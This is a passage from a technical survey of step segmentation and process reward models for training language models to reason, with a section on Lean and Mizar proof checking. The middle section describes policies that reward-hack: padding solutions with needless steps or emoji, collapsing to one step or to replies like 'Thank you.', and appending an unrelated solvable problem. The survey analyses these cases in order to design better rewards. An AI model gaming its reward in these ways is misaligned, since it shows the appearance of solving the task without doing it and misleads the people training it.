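This may also explain why random positions did so much harm here and almost none in AdaptiveStep's test. A misplaced score in that test could at worst lead to the wrong choice among finished answers, whereas in training the policy learns from every bad score and the damage builds up over many updates.

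The gain over methods that also use a PRM is small. Using entropy peaks gave 64.4%, while adding the average PRM score to the outcome reward gave 64.0%, a difference of two problems.

### When entropy cuts come too often

In *Believe Your Model*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of splitting a model's reasoning into steps while it was answering. They tracked the model's average confidence over each step and, when confidence dropped sharply, inserted the word "wait" to make the model reconsider. Splitting at every token whose entropy exceeded a threshold from earlier work made the steps too short, so they added a minimum step length of 200.

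Even then, cutting at blank lines worked better than cutting by entropy. Average accuracy over five sets of mathematics and science questions was 67.1% with blank lines, 66.0% with single line breaks and 63.1% with entropy cuts. Fixed windows of 256 to 2,048 tokens gave between 62.7% and 65.0%. Most of the gap between blank lines and entropy cuts came from graduate-level science questions, where it was 5.3 points, compared with an average of 1.8 points on the four mathematics competitions.

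This is an imperfect test of entropy boundaries because the minimum length prevents cuts at many of the uncertain tokens. It also tests when to interrupt a model rather than how to check its reasoning. But short steps would be a problem for a checker too. The model's answers averaged about 15,300 tokens, or 66 steps when split at blank lines. AdaptiveStep's 2% rule would cut an answer of that length into about 300 steps, and the checker would have to judge each one.

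### Grouping by subgoal

A developer can also group paragraphs by purpose, as He and colleagues did for DeltaBench. Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) use such groups for training in *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, splits long solutions into steps and writes a short description of each step's subgoal and the kind of reasoning involved. The model being trained learns to write such a description before each step, so after training it marks its own steps.

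With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised accuracy on 500 competition problems to 91.5%, compared with 82.4% for a version trained on step preferences without the descriptions. The comparison shows that planning in subgoals helped the model solve problems, but not that subgoals make better boundaries than blank lines. Xiong and colleagues used blank lines to divide the solutions when they analysed their rollouts.

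A separate model can use the whole solution to group paragraphs that belong to one calculation, but it adds a model call for every solution. A policy that marks its own steps avoids that call, but it must first be trained in the format, and it may change its markings if they affect its reward. *PDCR* rejected trained step markers because its training did not begin with a stage that teaches the format. It also considered AdaptiveStep, but chose line breaks and sentence endings because they were simple and allowed a fair comparison with an earlier method.

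### Mistakes made with confidence

The main objection to placing boundaries where the model is uncertain is that some mistakes are made with high confidence. If the model has learned a formula incorrectly or misread the question, it may assign high probability to the wrong tokens, and no boundary will appear there.

Suppose the model in the rectangle problem writes, with high confidence, that 2(w + 2w) is 5w. Its uncertainty may be high when it sets up the equation and then stay low until the end, so lines 3 to 6 form a single step. A checker can still catch the mistake and reject the step, but the rejection doesn't show which of the four lines is wrong. The objection is therefore mostly about locating errors. Confident mistakes would be the hardest to locate, because confident passages produce the longest steps.

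Confident mistakes cause more trouble for other uses of the boundaries. A PRM that intervenes only at uncertain tokens cannot replace a confident mistake. EDU-PRM could even mark the sound piece before a boundary as wrong, if the model makes the same confident mistake on both branches after it and every answer below is therefore wrong. Ordinary rollouts have this weakness too, but random sampling gives them some chance of avoiding the mistake.

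The evidence on how often this happens is indirect. In AdaptiveStep's data, formulas contained over five times as many cuts as their share of the tokens would predict, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that traced many errors in word problems to wrong calculations. So the boundaries are concentrated where mistakes are common, but not necessarily at the mistakes themselves, since a model may be uncertain about a hard calculation it gets right and confident about an easy one it gets wrong.

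Yang and colleagues, however, found many wrong answers with high confidence and many right ones with low confidence. Their best method of using confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones classified 60.5% of them correctly. Calling every answer right would have done better, since about 69% were right. These figures are for confidence in whole answers, and confidence at single tokens could be more informative.

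A more direct test would be to count how many of the first errors marked in ProcessBench are near an uncertainty boundary. A researcher would need to compare that count with chance, because random cuts at 2% of tokens would land within five tokens of about 20% of errors. AdaptiveStep, EDU-PRM and PRPO don't report such a count. Until someone does, a developer who uses these boundaries could also force a cut after a set number of tokens, which would at least limit the length of any step that contains a confident mistake.

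## How can a model raise its reward by changing how many steps it writes?

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) mentions reports of policies exploiting reward models by writing many needless steps (step inflation) or very few steps (step collapse), without improving accuracy. Which one happens depends on how training turns step scores into a reward, and simple arithmetic is usually enough to predict it.

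### Averages reward padding

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM that writes out its reasons before each verdict, and then used it to train a policy. They had no answer key for the PRM's labels, so another model verified each solution 16 times and each step got the majority verdict. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had first learned from 113,000 worked solutions to put every step inside tags, so it set the step boundaries itself.

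One of their four reward designs was

r = 0.4(k/n) + 0.6y,

where k of the n steps are correct and y is 1 if the PRM accepts the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the answer is wrong and exactly one step is wrong.

| Steps written | Steps marked correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 39 | 0.39 |

Writing the solution in 40 steps instead of 5 doesn't make it better. Padding can't raise the reward for a failed solution above 0.4, and a solution with no faults earns 1 at any length, so the model has an incentive to pad only when the process reward model (PRM) finds a fault.

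GRPO magnifies even a gain of 0.04, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the spread. Suppose every attempt at a hard problem fails with one wrong step, and half the attempts have five steps while the other half have ten. The mean reward is 0.34 and the spread is 0.02, so the longer attempts get +1 and the shorter ones −1. Right and wrong answers get the same +1 and −1 in a group split evenly between them. If only the final answer were rewarded, the policy would learn nothing from a problem it always fails, but with this reward it learns to pad its solutions with extra steps.

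In training, the reward and the average number of steps rose together. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for the bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy reached the right answer in 19 steps at training step 80 and in 39 steps at training step 270. Only the longer solution lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16, an error it corrects two lines later. If the PRM marked that line wrong, it would lower the reward by 0.010 in a 39-step solution, about half as much as in a 19-step one.

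The design that rewards only the PRM's final verdict had the lowest accuracy of the four, averaging 41.1% on three sets of competition problems. The best design averaged 44.0%. The two smallest sets have 30 problems each, so the gap of about three points could come from a few problems.

The best design, Selective Advantage, also starts from the final verdict, but cancels the training signal on any step whose own verdict disagrees with it. Sound steps in a failed solution are therefore not penalized. Without a penalty on the number of steps, this design increased the step count even more than the average did. The PRM judged very long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps wrong. Since a failed solution is penalized only for steps marked wrong, writing at length let failed solutions avoid most of the penalty.

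### Dividing by the number of steps

The remaining design, which came from earlier work, gives each of the K steps in a solution 1/K if it is correct and −1/K if it is wrong. A fully correct solution earns 1 however many steps it has, so the design seems neutral about the number of steps.

The trouble comes from the normalising. Training subtracts the mean m of all the step rewards in the group, divides by their spread s, and credits each step with its own result plus those of all later steps. The first step of a fully correct solution therefore gets

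K × (1/K − m)/s = (1 − Km)/s.

Each step the policy writes subtracts m from its credit. When m is positive, as it usually is if most steps are correct, the credit falls as the number of steps K grows.

In a group of two correct solutions, one with five steps and one with ten, the mean step reward is 0.133 and the spread is 0.047, so the first step of the short solution gets +7.1 and the first step of the long one gets −7.1. Rahman and colleagues gave this signal a weight of 0.2, which reduces the values to ±1.4. The final verdict can't offset this difference because both solutions are correct and get the same verdict. If most steps were wrong, m would be negative and the same formula would favour more steps.

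Without a penalty on step count, the policy collapsed after an initial period into putting whole solutions inside a single pair of step tags. The PRM still tried to read the text as several steps, but it typically marked the first one correct, so the solution received the full score of 1/1.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) met the same problem in *Stop Summation*. When they subtracted the average step reward of the other attempts from each step's reward, the policy ended up writing one step with an enormous number of tokens. They fixed this by spreading the subtraction over the maximum response length of 8,192 tokens, so the number of steps no longer affected the amount subtracted.

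### Adding up the scores

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model gains by adding any step that scores above zero, however poor the step is. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, on the sum of its PRM scores plus a reward for the right answer. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Solve.", which scored 0.93. Later it wrote single words and an emoji, which still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total came to 146.42, while a right answer was worth only 1. The model was less accurate than one trained on the answer reward alone.

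A better PRM would have scored the emoji at zero or below. But a harmless restatement is correct, so even a checker that never makes mistakes, as is nearly true of a proof assistant, would score it as a good step. If the reward is a plain sum of step scores, a model could still raise it by adding restatements.

Cheng and colleagues' PRM gave negative scores to wrong steps, but summing the scores still failed. They show why with a nine-step solution from their training runs. The first three steps are "thinking" about the problem, and the other six try to solve it. Under the sum, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The last column shows the credit under the method they proposed instead.

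| Step | PRM score | Credit, sum | Credit, softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The sum makes the thinking steps more likely and every solution step less likely, including step 4, which was fine. A policy that stopped after step 3 would collect 2.71, more than the 2.54 it got for attempting the solution. Policies trained this way learned to think about problems without solving them. Training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Adding known answers for some of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

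### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng and colleagues' remedy, PURE, values a solution by its lowest step score. The worst step and everything before it get that score as credit, and later steps get nothing. In practice they soften the minimum by replacing each score rᵢ with

rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

which puts most of the weight on the lowest scores when T is small. The table uses T = 1 for illustration, and training used 0.1. The largest penalty falls on step 5, the first wrong one.

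With a softened minimum, as with an average, a model can raise its reward by adding good steps, though only slightly. Take a solution whose worst step scores 0.3 and whose other steps all score 0.9. At T = 0.1, the total is 0.31 with five good steps and 0.35 with forty. If the worst step is clearly wrong and scores −0.5, the effect is negligible.

The method let Cheng and colleagues train on PRM scores without an immediate collapse. They used about 8,000 competition problems and a PRM trained on the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy on the five benchmarks for three kinds of reward. In the last column, the policy also got a reward for correct answers on a random tenth of the problems.

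| Base model | Before training | Known answers only | PRM only | PRM and 10% known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The runs with a PRM reached the same accuracy as the run with known answers only in about 30% as many training steps. The mixture's lead in accuracy is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, where the mixture got 82.5% and the other two got 60.0%, a difference of nine problems out of 40. On the other four benchmarks, the three averages are within a point of each other. The scores also come from each run's best saved checkpoint, which makes all the runs look better. Still, the mixture came first on all three base models.

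The stronger argument for using the known answers is that they kept training stable. With PRM scores alone, every run eventually went wrong, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run at training step 270. The policy began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, which Cheng and colleagues call zero-step solutions. The PRM reads from left to right, so its score for "Thank you." can't reflect the fact that no mathematics follows, and it detects no error.

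In the nine-step example, scoring by the minimum still rewards stopping early. A policy that stopped after the thinking would have a minimum of 0.75, against −0.70 for the full attempt. Taking the minimum removes only the extra reward for thinking at greater length. A short reply with no errors can score as well as a perfect proof, so something else has to check that the reply answers the problem.

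Checking against known answers doesn't stop every kind of padding either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM scores, training collapsed at update 365, only five updates after long, highly repetitive solutions with right answers first appeared. These solutions passed the answer check, and repeating a sound step doesn't lower the minimum step score.

The minimum also favours fewer steps if the PRM often rejects sound ones. Suppose a sound step scores 0.9, except that 2% of the time the PRM wrongly gives it 0.1. False alarms accumulate with the number of steps, as they do in error localisation, and the expected minimum for a flawless solution of n steps is

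0.1 + 0.8 × 0.98ⁿ.

The reward is 0.88 for one step, 0.82 for five, 0.63 for twenty and 0.39 for fifty. A policy could therefore more than double its reward by merging fifty steps into one, provided a long step is no more likely to set off a false alarm than a short one. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, fifty steps would get 0.86, so merging them would gain little.

Multiplying the step scores favours fewer steps even without false alarms. Using only the last step's score makes the number of steps irrelevant, but the policy then needs only a good last step to earn a high reward.

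### Paying for progress

Another approach pays for each step's effect on the chance of success. Let V(t) be the probability of reaching the right answer after step t, with V(0) the probability before the first step. Step t earns V(t) − V(t − 1). Added up over n steps, everything in the middle cancels:

[V(1) − V(0)] + [V(2) − V(1)] + … + [V(n) − V(n − 1)] = V(n) − V(0).

Suppose the chance of success, V(t), starts at 0.4 and goes to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 over three steps. If each step's reward is the change in V(t), the rewards are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, for a total of 0.5. If the policy splits the last step in two at a point where V(t) is 0.7, each half gets 0.2 and the total is still 0.5. A restatement that leaves V(t) unchanged gets no reward. If each step's reward were V(t) itself, the total would be 2.0 for the original three steps and 2.7 after the split.

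Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argued early for such rewards in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). They found that when the step reward was the chance of success itself, estimated with a strong model, the trained policies produced only rephrasings of the question. The strong model can solve the problem from almost any starting point, so a step that merely rephrases the question still scores highly.

Measuring progress avoids that, but it requires choosing whose chance of success to measure. Setlur and colleagues show that if it is the policy's own, training makes exactly the same updates as it would with the final answer alone. They therefore use a second model, the prover, to finish the solutions. The prover's strength affects how clearly progress shows. One kind of prover makes K attempts with the policy and keeps the best, so if the policy's success rate is Q, the prover's is 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. If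 a step raises Q from 2% to 5%, a prover with four attempts goes from 8% to 19%, which makes the progress much easier to see. But if a step raises Q from 50% to 70%, a prover with 32 attempts succeeds practically every time both before and after the step, so its success rate barely reflects the progress.

The experiments trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Adding progress rewards to the answer reward raised test accuracy by more than 7 points over a learned answer reward alone, and the larger gains came about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both model sizes. The models were small by 2024 standards, and the study measured accuracy rather than step inflation, so the evidence that progress rewards prevent step inflation is mostly the algebra.

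### When the estimate of progress is wrong

In practice V is an estimate. If the estimate after step t is off by e(t), the total becomes

V(n) − V(0) + e(n) − e(0).

The estimator's errors at intermediate steps also cancel. The starting error e(0) is the same for every attempt at a problem, so it doesn't favour any of them. The final error e(n) varies between attempts, so a policy can learn to write endings that the estimator overrates, and extra steps raise its reward if they help it do this. When the answer is known, a developer can remove this error by replacing the last estimate with the real result.

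Estimation errors in the middle of a solution still send credit to the wrong step. Suppose the estimate is 0.1 too high after a restatement and correct again one step later. The restatement gets 0.1 too much credit, and the next step gets 0.1 too little. If training credits each step only with its own change in the estimate, as in Setlur and colleagues' method for the progress part of the reward, the policy learns to restate more often, even though the total for the solution is unaffected.

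The cancellation also depends on counting every rise and fall in full. If a developer ignores the falls, an estimate that wavers between 0.5 and 0.6 adds 0.1 to the reward each time it rises, and the model can again raise its reward by padding.

In *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025), the change in success was zero at most steps because progress often takes several steps, and this left the policy with little to learn from. When a step has no effect, the method therefore looks a limited number of steps ahead and, if it finds a large change, credits the earlier step with a discounted share of it. This is reasonable when the earlier step laid real groundwork, but filler written just before a large change gets a share too. In principle, a policy could collect a share for each filler step it adds, up to the number of steps the method looks ahead.

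### Locating only the first mistake

In *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model finds the first mistake in each failed solution, which divides the text into a valid part and a faulty part. Splitting a sentence in two doesn't change either part, so the number of steps can't affect the reward, though the number of tokens still can.

Let A be the ordinary GRPO signal for a right answer and −B the signal for a wrong answer. Every token in a right solution gets A − b. In a failed solution, the tokens before the first mistake get λA − b and the rest get −B − b. The developer chooses λ to set how much to reward the valid part, and subtracting b makes the average over all tokens zero.

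Han and colleagues give two conditions under which a policy can't profit from length alone:

- A right solution must always earn more in total than a failed one, however long. It is enough for λ to be below the average length of right solutions divided by the maximum length, which was about 0.3 in their runs.
- Lengthening the valid part of a failed solution must not raise its total. This requires λA − b to be zero or less. With b around 0.05, λ has to be very small, and they set it to 0.

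Suppose six of twelve solutions are right, all twelve have 1,000 tokens, and each wrong one goes wrong halfway through. A and B are both 1. With λ = 0, b is 0.25, so each token in the valid part gets −0.25, and 100 tokens of filler there lower the solution's total by about 25. With λ = 1, b is 0.5, so each of those tokens gets +0.5, and the same filler raises the total by about 50.

The second condition depends on b being positive, because with a negative b the valid part would get a positive signal even at λ = 0. Under the paper's formula, b is positive when correct solutions are longer on average than the faulty parts of failed ones. This is likely when failed solutions go wrong around the middle, as they did for most of the training. But b could be negative on problems where the policy keeps writing for thousands of tokens after its first mistake.

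Solutions that hit the length limit need a separate rule, because a teacher might find no mistake in an unfinished solution and treat all of it as valid. Han and colleagues count every such solution as entirely faulty.

They tried three values of λ with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Reward | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
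| λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

At λ = 1, the solutions grew by 30% and accuracy fell slightly, as the analysis predicts. At λ = 0.5, the solutions didn't grow, even though this value breaks both conditions. So breaking the conditions doesn't necessarily lead to padding. One reason may be that the teacher is instructed to treat repetitive or incoherent text as a mistake, so the easiest kinds of filler end the valid part of the solution.

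The method relies on the teacher finding the first mistake in a solution. Given a correct reference solution, the strongest teacher placed the mistake within one sentence of the human label about 80% of the time, and Qwen3-32B did so 57% of the time. Training with either teacher still gave better results than GRPO. When the strongest teacher only judged whole solutions as right or wrong, accuracy was 62.4%, so most of the gain came from splitting solutions at the first mistake.

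### Requiring a minimum number of steps

A policy can drop its steps even when no reward depends on their number or quality. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) had a policy break each problem into subproblems, solve them, and then solve the original. The correct answers to the subproblems were unknown, so the reward for solving depended only on the final answer. Without a minimum number of subproblems, the policy stopped producing useful ones and went back to solving the problem directly.

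One training method gave no reward for dividing a problem into fewer than three subproblems. A division also earned nothing if every solution based on it was wrong but another division of the same problem led to a right answer. With these rules, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 46.1% on four sets of competition problems, against 37.5% after ordinary training.

A policy can write the minimum number of subproblems without working through them. The share of solutions in which the model answered its subproblems one by one fell from 72.1% to 42.6% after a longer round of training on hard problems. Solutions that address each subproblem in turn are easier to check. When Liang and colleagues withheld the reward from any solution that skipped a subproblem, the share rose to 92.1%, but average accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 51.3% without this rule.

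### Which remedy to use

Gao and colleagues proposed two simple fixes for summing step scores, called Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so adding steps can never raise the total. But if η is 0.9 and sound steps tend to score 0.8, each step receives −0.1, and a policy can raise its total from −1.0 to −0.2 by packing ten steps into two. Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring scores, so the middle scores cancel in the sum, as they do with progress rewards.

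*rePIRL* (2026) uses an average instead of a sum when training the reward model, also to limit hacking. Rahman and colleagues' results show that an average is risky if the policy's own reward depends on it. A developer can also limit the number of steps. *Break the Block* (2026) trains a model to place its own block markers and rewards it block by block. With no limit, the model split single calculations into fragments, which increased its reward. With a suitable limit, the blocks matched meaningful steps.

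| Remedy | Does padding pay? | Does merging steps pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clip | No | Yes, if sound steps score below the threshold |
| Minimum score | Barely | Yes, if false alarms are common |
| Progress | Only if it inflates the estimate | Only if it inflates the estimate |
| First mistake, λ = 0 | No, while b is positive | No |
| Maximum number of steps | Up to the limit | Unaffected |
| Minimum number of steps | Unaffected | Down to the limit |

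On this reasoning, progress rewards and first-mistake rewards are the soundest choices, because they don't depend on where the policy puts its step boundaries. They also take more resources, since progress rewards need rollouts from a prover and first-mistake rewards need a capable teacher. The minimum needs only an existing PRM and known answers for some problems. None of these studies tests all the remedies on the same policy, so this ranking rests more on the algebra than on experiments.

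Rewarding only a PRM's final verdict, and not the steps, is simpler still, but a policy can exploit that too. In Rahman and colleagues' runs without strict format rules, the policy failed its assigned problem and then added an unrelated one that it could solve, such as multiplying a matrix by −½. The PRM gave the whole response full marks, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Requiring exactly one answer, with nothing after it, fixed this.

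*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, describes web agents that earned a reward for each field they filled in and kept filling in fields without ever submitting the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds prevents this, but an agent that hasn't yet succeeded at anything then gets no signal. The guide recommends always rewarding progress that a program can verify from the state of the website, and withholding only secondary rewards, such as those for efficiency, until the agent reaches its goal.

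## What does a proof assistant's verdict on each tactic add?

A process reward model (PRM) can misjudge steps, so rewards based on one have to allow for its errors. A proof assistant almost never accepts a bad step, but the policy has to write its argument in a formal language instead of ordinary prose.

*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) describes how Lean, a popular proof assistant, builds and checks a proof. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the facts available for proving it. A proof starts with one goal, the theorem itself. A tactic is a command that changes a goal, splits it into several or closes it, and the proof is finished when no goals remain. While the tactics run, Lean builds a fully detailed proof called the proof term. A small program, the kernel, then checks the proof term against the basic rules of Lean's logic.

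### A proof in three tactics

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a short example in which the task is to show that moving the line y = −3x + 5 down by 3 units gives y = −3x + 2. Lean starts with the formula for y as a known fact, labelled h.

| Tactic | What it does | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | For every x, y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `intro x` | Takes an arbitrary x | y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
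| `rw [h]` | Replaces y with its formula | (−3x + 5) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `ring` | Works out the algebra on both sides | None |

Even here, the number of steps depends on how one counts. Lean's log of this proof has four entries because it lists the h inside the brackets separately.

### Where the error message points

Ji and colleagues also show a proof that fails. The theorem is that if x is irrational and y is a non-zero rational number, then xy is irrational. A model wrote four tactics:

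1. Assume that x is irrational.
2. Record that y, treated as a real number, isn't zero.
3. Conclude that xy is irrational, using a library theorem and the fact from tactic 2.
4. Use that conclusion to close the goal.

Lean reported an error in tactic 3, with the line number, and identified the fact from tactic 2 as the problem. The library theorem requires "y isn't zero" as a statement about a rational number, but the model had supplied it as a statement about a real number. Lean treats these as different facts, though a mathematician would read them as the same.

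This message is more precise than a verdict on the whole tactic because it points to one ingredient. But the model repaired the proof by rewriting tactic 2, which Lean had accepted, and left tactic 3 alone. It could also have kept tactic 2 and changed tactic 3 to use the theorem's original assumption about y. Lean's first error marks the first tactic that fails, but a person might reasonably place the mistake one step earlier.

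The proof assistant's messages are useful for repairing proofs. Ji and colleagues trained two models to revise their proofs using these messages, then tested the models on MiniF2F, a set of 244 formal competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. One model solved 64.7% of the problems with its first proofs and 68.4% after one round of revision. Ordinary training without the messages reached 65.5%. Revision also gives the model an extra try, so the messages may not account for all of the gain. The other model was stronger to begin with and improved only from 75.4% to 76.6%.

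### Why the cut doesn't affect soundness

The kernel checks the finished proof term, regardless of how the tactics divided the work. If a bug in a tactic produces a faulty proof term, the kernel rejects the term. The number of tactics therefore doesn't affect the soundness of a completed proof.

PRMs offer no comparable guarantee. A PRM can approve every step of an argument that fails as a whole, and cutting a solution more finely gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. Lean would reject the earlier proof that covered positive and negative numbers but omitted zero. Splitting the claim into three cases creates three goals, and the goal for zero stays open until a tactic closes it. Lean would also reject a circular argument, because a tactic can use only facts that already have a proof. Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant.

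Proof assistants sometimes reject valid arguments, because a tactic may be too weak to prove a true statement or may run out of time. Several small tactics can succeed where one large tactic fails. Step size therefore affects how many valid proofs are accepted, how much computing they need and how much one can learn from a failure, but it doesn't cause the proof assistant to accept invalid proofs.

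### How much one tactic can do

Tactics vary in how much reasoning they cover. In the example above, `rw` replaced one term with another, while `ring` did all the remaining algebra. Other tactics search for a proof. For instance, `nlinarith` tries to prove an inequality by multiplying and adding available inequalities. Ji and colleagues note that one powerful tactic can replace dozens of manual steps.

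*Checking proofs*, by Alama and Kahle, shows how much a proof's length can depend on the size of its steps. Its example is a fact about sets: x belongs to exactly one of the sets X and Y if and only if "x is in X" and "x is in Y" have different truth values. The proof takes three steps in Mizar, an older proof assistant, and 44 lines in a textbook system of logic where each line applies a single rule. Alama and Kahle prefer the short version because its two main steps, which apply one definition and then another, are the heart of the argument and are hard to see in the long version. They also point out that deleting a middle step can make a proof harder to understand even when the software still accepts it.

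The failure of a large tactic gives less information about what went wrong. If `rw` fails, the goal usually doesn't contain the term it was supposed to replace. If a search such as `nlinarith` fails, the statement may be false, a needed fact may be missing, or the search may have stopped too soon. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) compares two attempts at a 1960 olympiad problem that asks for a proof that x is less than 45/8. One model went almost straight to `nlinarith`, which failed. Another first set up a proof by contradiction and proved some intermediate facts, and then `nlinarith` succeeded.

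### Mizar's limit on a single step

Lean puts no limit on how much of a proof one tactic may do, apart from time and memory, but Mizar limits the size of each step. *Mizar in a Nutshell*, by Grabowski, Korniłowicz and Naumowicz, describes how the user states a new fact and lists the earlier facts that justify it. The checker then assumes that the new fact is false and looks for a contradiction. If its limited search finds none, it prints "This inference is not accepted", and the user has to add intermediate steps.

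The limit comes from research on which inferences count as obvious. Alama and Kahle restate Martin Davis's 1981 definition. In plain terms, a step is obvious if some proof of it applies each general fact ("for all" statement) at most once. Suppose we know that 0 is even and that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. "2 is even" is then an obvious step because it uses the general fact once. "4 is even" uses it twice, so the author must first state that 2 is even.

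Boris, a user of the Mizar mailing list, reported a case in which Mizar rejected a claim as one step but accepted it as two. The claim was that if the points A, B and C are all different, then so are C, B and A. The one-step version failed with the message "Too many instantiations". In the two-step version, the first step used the definition of "all different" to get A ≠ B, A ≠ C and B ≠ C, and the second used the definition again to put the points in the new order.

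Under Davis's definition, the checker must still find the right way to apply each general fact. Rudnicki (2004), in *Unique substitution*, recalls a simpler version from 1987 in which the facts themselves must determine the choice. Rudnicki also stressed that a step the checker rejects may still be valid. Alama and Kahle quote the 1987 comparison of the checker to a person who can't see why a conclusion follows but agrees after hearing more explanation.

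Mizar's own limit seems stricter than Davis's. Alama and Kahle give a short proof that if X is a subset of Y, then X is a subset of the union of Z and Y. The proof uses three lemmas, and Mizar rejects every attempt to shorten it. Yet the result follows from just two of the lemmas, each applied once: Y is a subset of the union, and a subset of a subset is a subset. By Davis's definition, this should pass as a single step. Mizar accepts it only after a change that Alama and Kahle describe as letting the checker use two general facts per step instead of one.

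According to TPTP's *Mizar Proof Structure*, the aim is to accept steps that are neither too strong nor too simple for people to follow. Davis's definition of an obvious inference matches human judgement only roughly, since it includes any valid inference that uses only "and", "or", "not" and "if", even one that combines hundreds of statements. But it is an explicit rule about how much reasoning a step may contain, unlike a rule about blank lines. Lightman and colleagues' labellers enforced something similar by hand when they marked a correct step as negative because it contained too much arithmetic to check easily. Both rules stop a policy from packing everything into one step, but the policy can still write too many steps.

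### Turning tactic verdicts into rewards

Kim and Yun used Lean's verdicts to train two 7-billion-parameter models on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts at each. Lean parses every attempt into a tree, from which they take the tactics in the order they start. A tactic with no error in Lean's log is locally valid, meaning it is a legitimate move from its goal. A proof made up entirely of such tactics can still leave goals open.

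Each tactic gets one of three scores:

- 1 if the whole proof passes.
- −0.05 if the proof fails but the tactic comes before the first error.
- −0.1 if the proof fails and the tactic is the first faulty one or comes after it.

Training then lowers each tactic's score by the share of the four attempts that passed and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO signal, but only at the tactic's first token, which usually names the tactic. If one attempt in four passes, the tactics in the successful proof get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. In a failed proof, the valid tactics get −0.30 and the others −0.35. A valid tactic in a failed proof is therefore penalized almost as much as a faulty one, and most of the signal still depends on whether the whole proof passed.

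The table shows results for one of the models, STP-Lean. ProofNet is a set of 186 undergraduate problems, and a problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 or 64 attempts passes.

| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Whole-proof verdict only (GRPO) | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Same penalty for every tactic in a failed proof | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
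| Errors not carried forward | 56.4% | 58.2% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| Full method | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |

The full method beats GRPO by 1.2 to 1.4 points in three columns and ties in the fourth. On the other model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, it leads by 0.4 to 1.0 points in all four columns.

The third row helps separate the effect of Lean's verdicts from the effect of giving extra weight to the whole-proof result at the start of each tactic. In that run, every tactic in a failed proof got −0.1, so training used Lean to find where tactics start but did not use its verdicts. Restoring the verdicts changed the four results by −0.6, +0.5, +1.0 and +0.9 points. The average change is a little under half of the full method's average lead over GRPO, and the rest of the lead came from the extra weight. One point is only about two problems on either test, so both shares are very uncertain.

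Where the credit went within a tactic mattered about as much. With 64 attempts on MiniF2F, putting it on the first token gave 59.2%, compared with 57.8% for spreading it over all the tactic's tokens and 57.5% for putting it on the last token. Kim and Yun think the first token matters most because choosing a tactic largely determines what comes next.

The gains are small, but the method adds almost no computation, because GRPO already needs Lean to check every proof and the tactic verdicts can be read from the log. Labeling the same tactics with rollouts would take several new completions per tactic. Kim and Yun didn't compare their method with a PRM, because they knew of no large set of step labels for Lean proofs.

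### Valid tactics that lead nowhere

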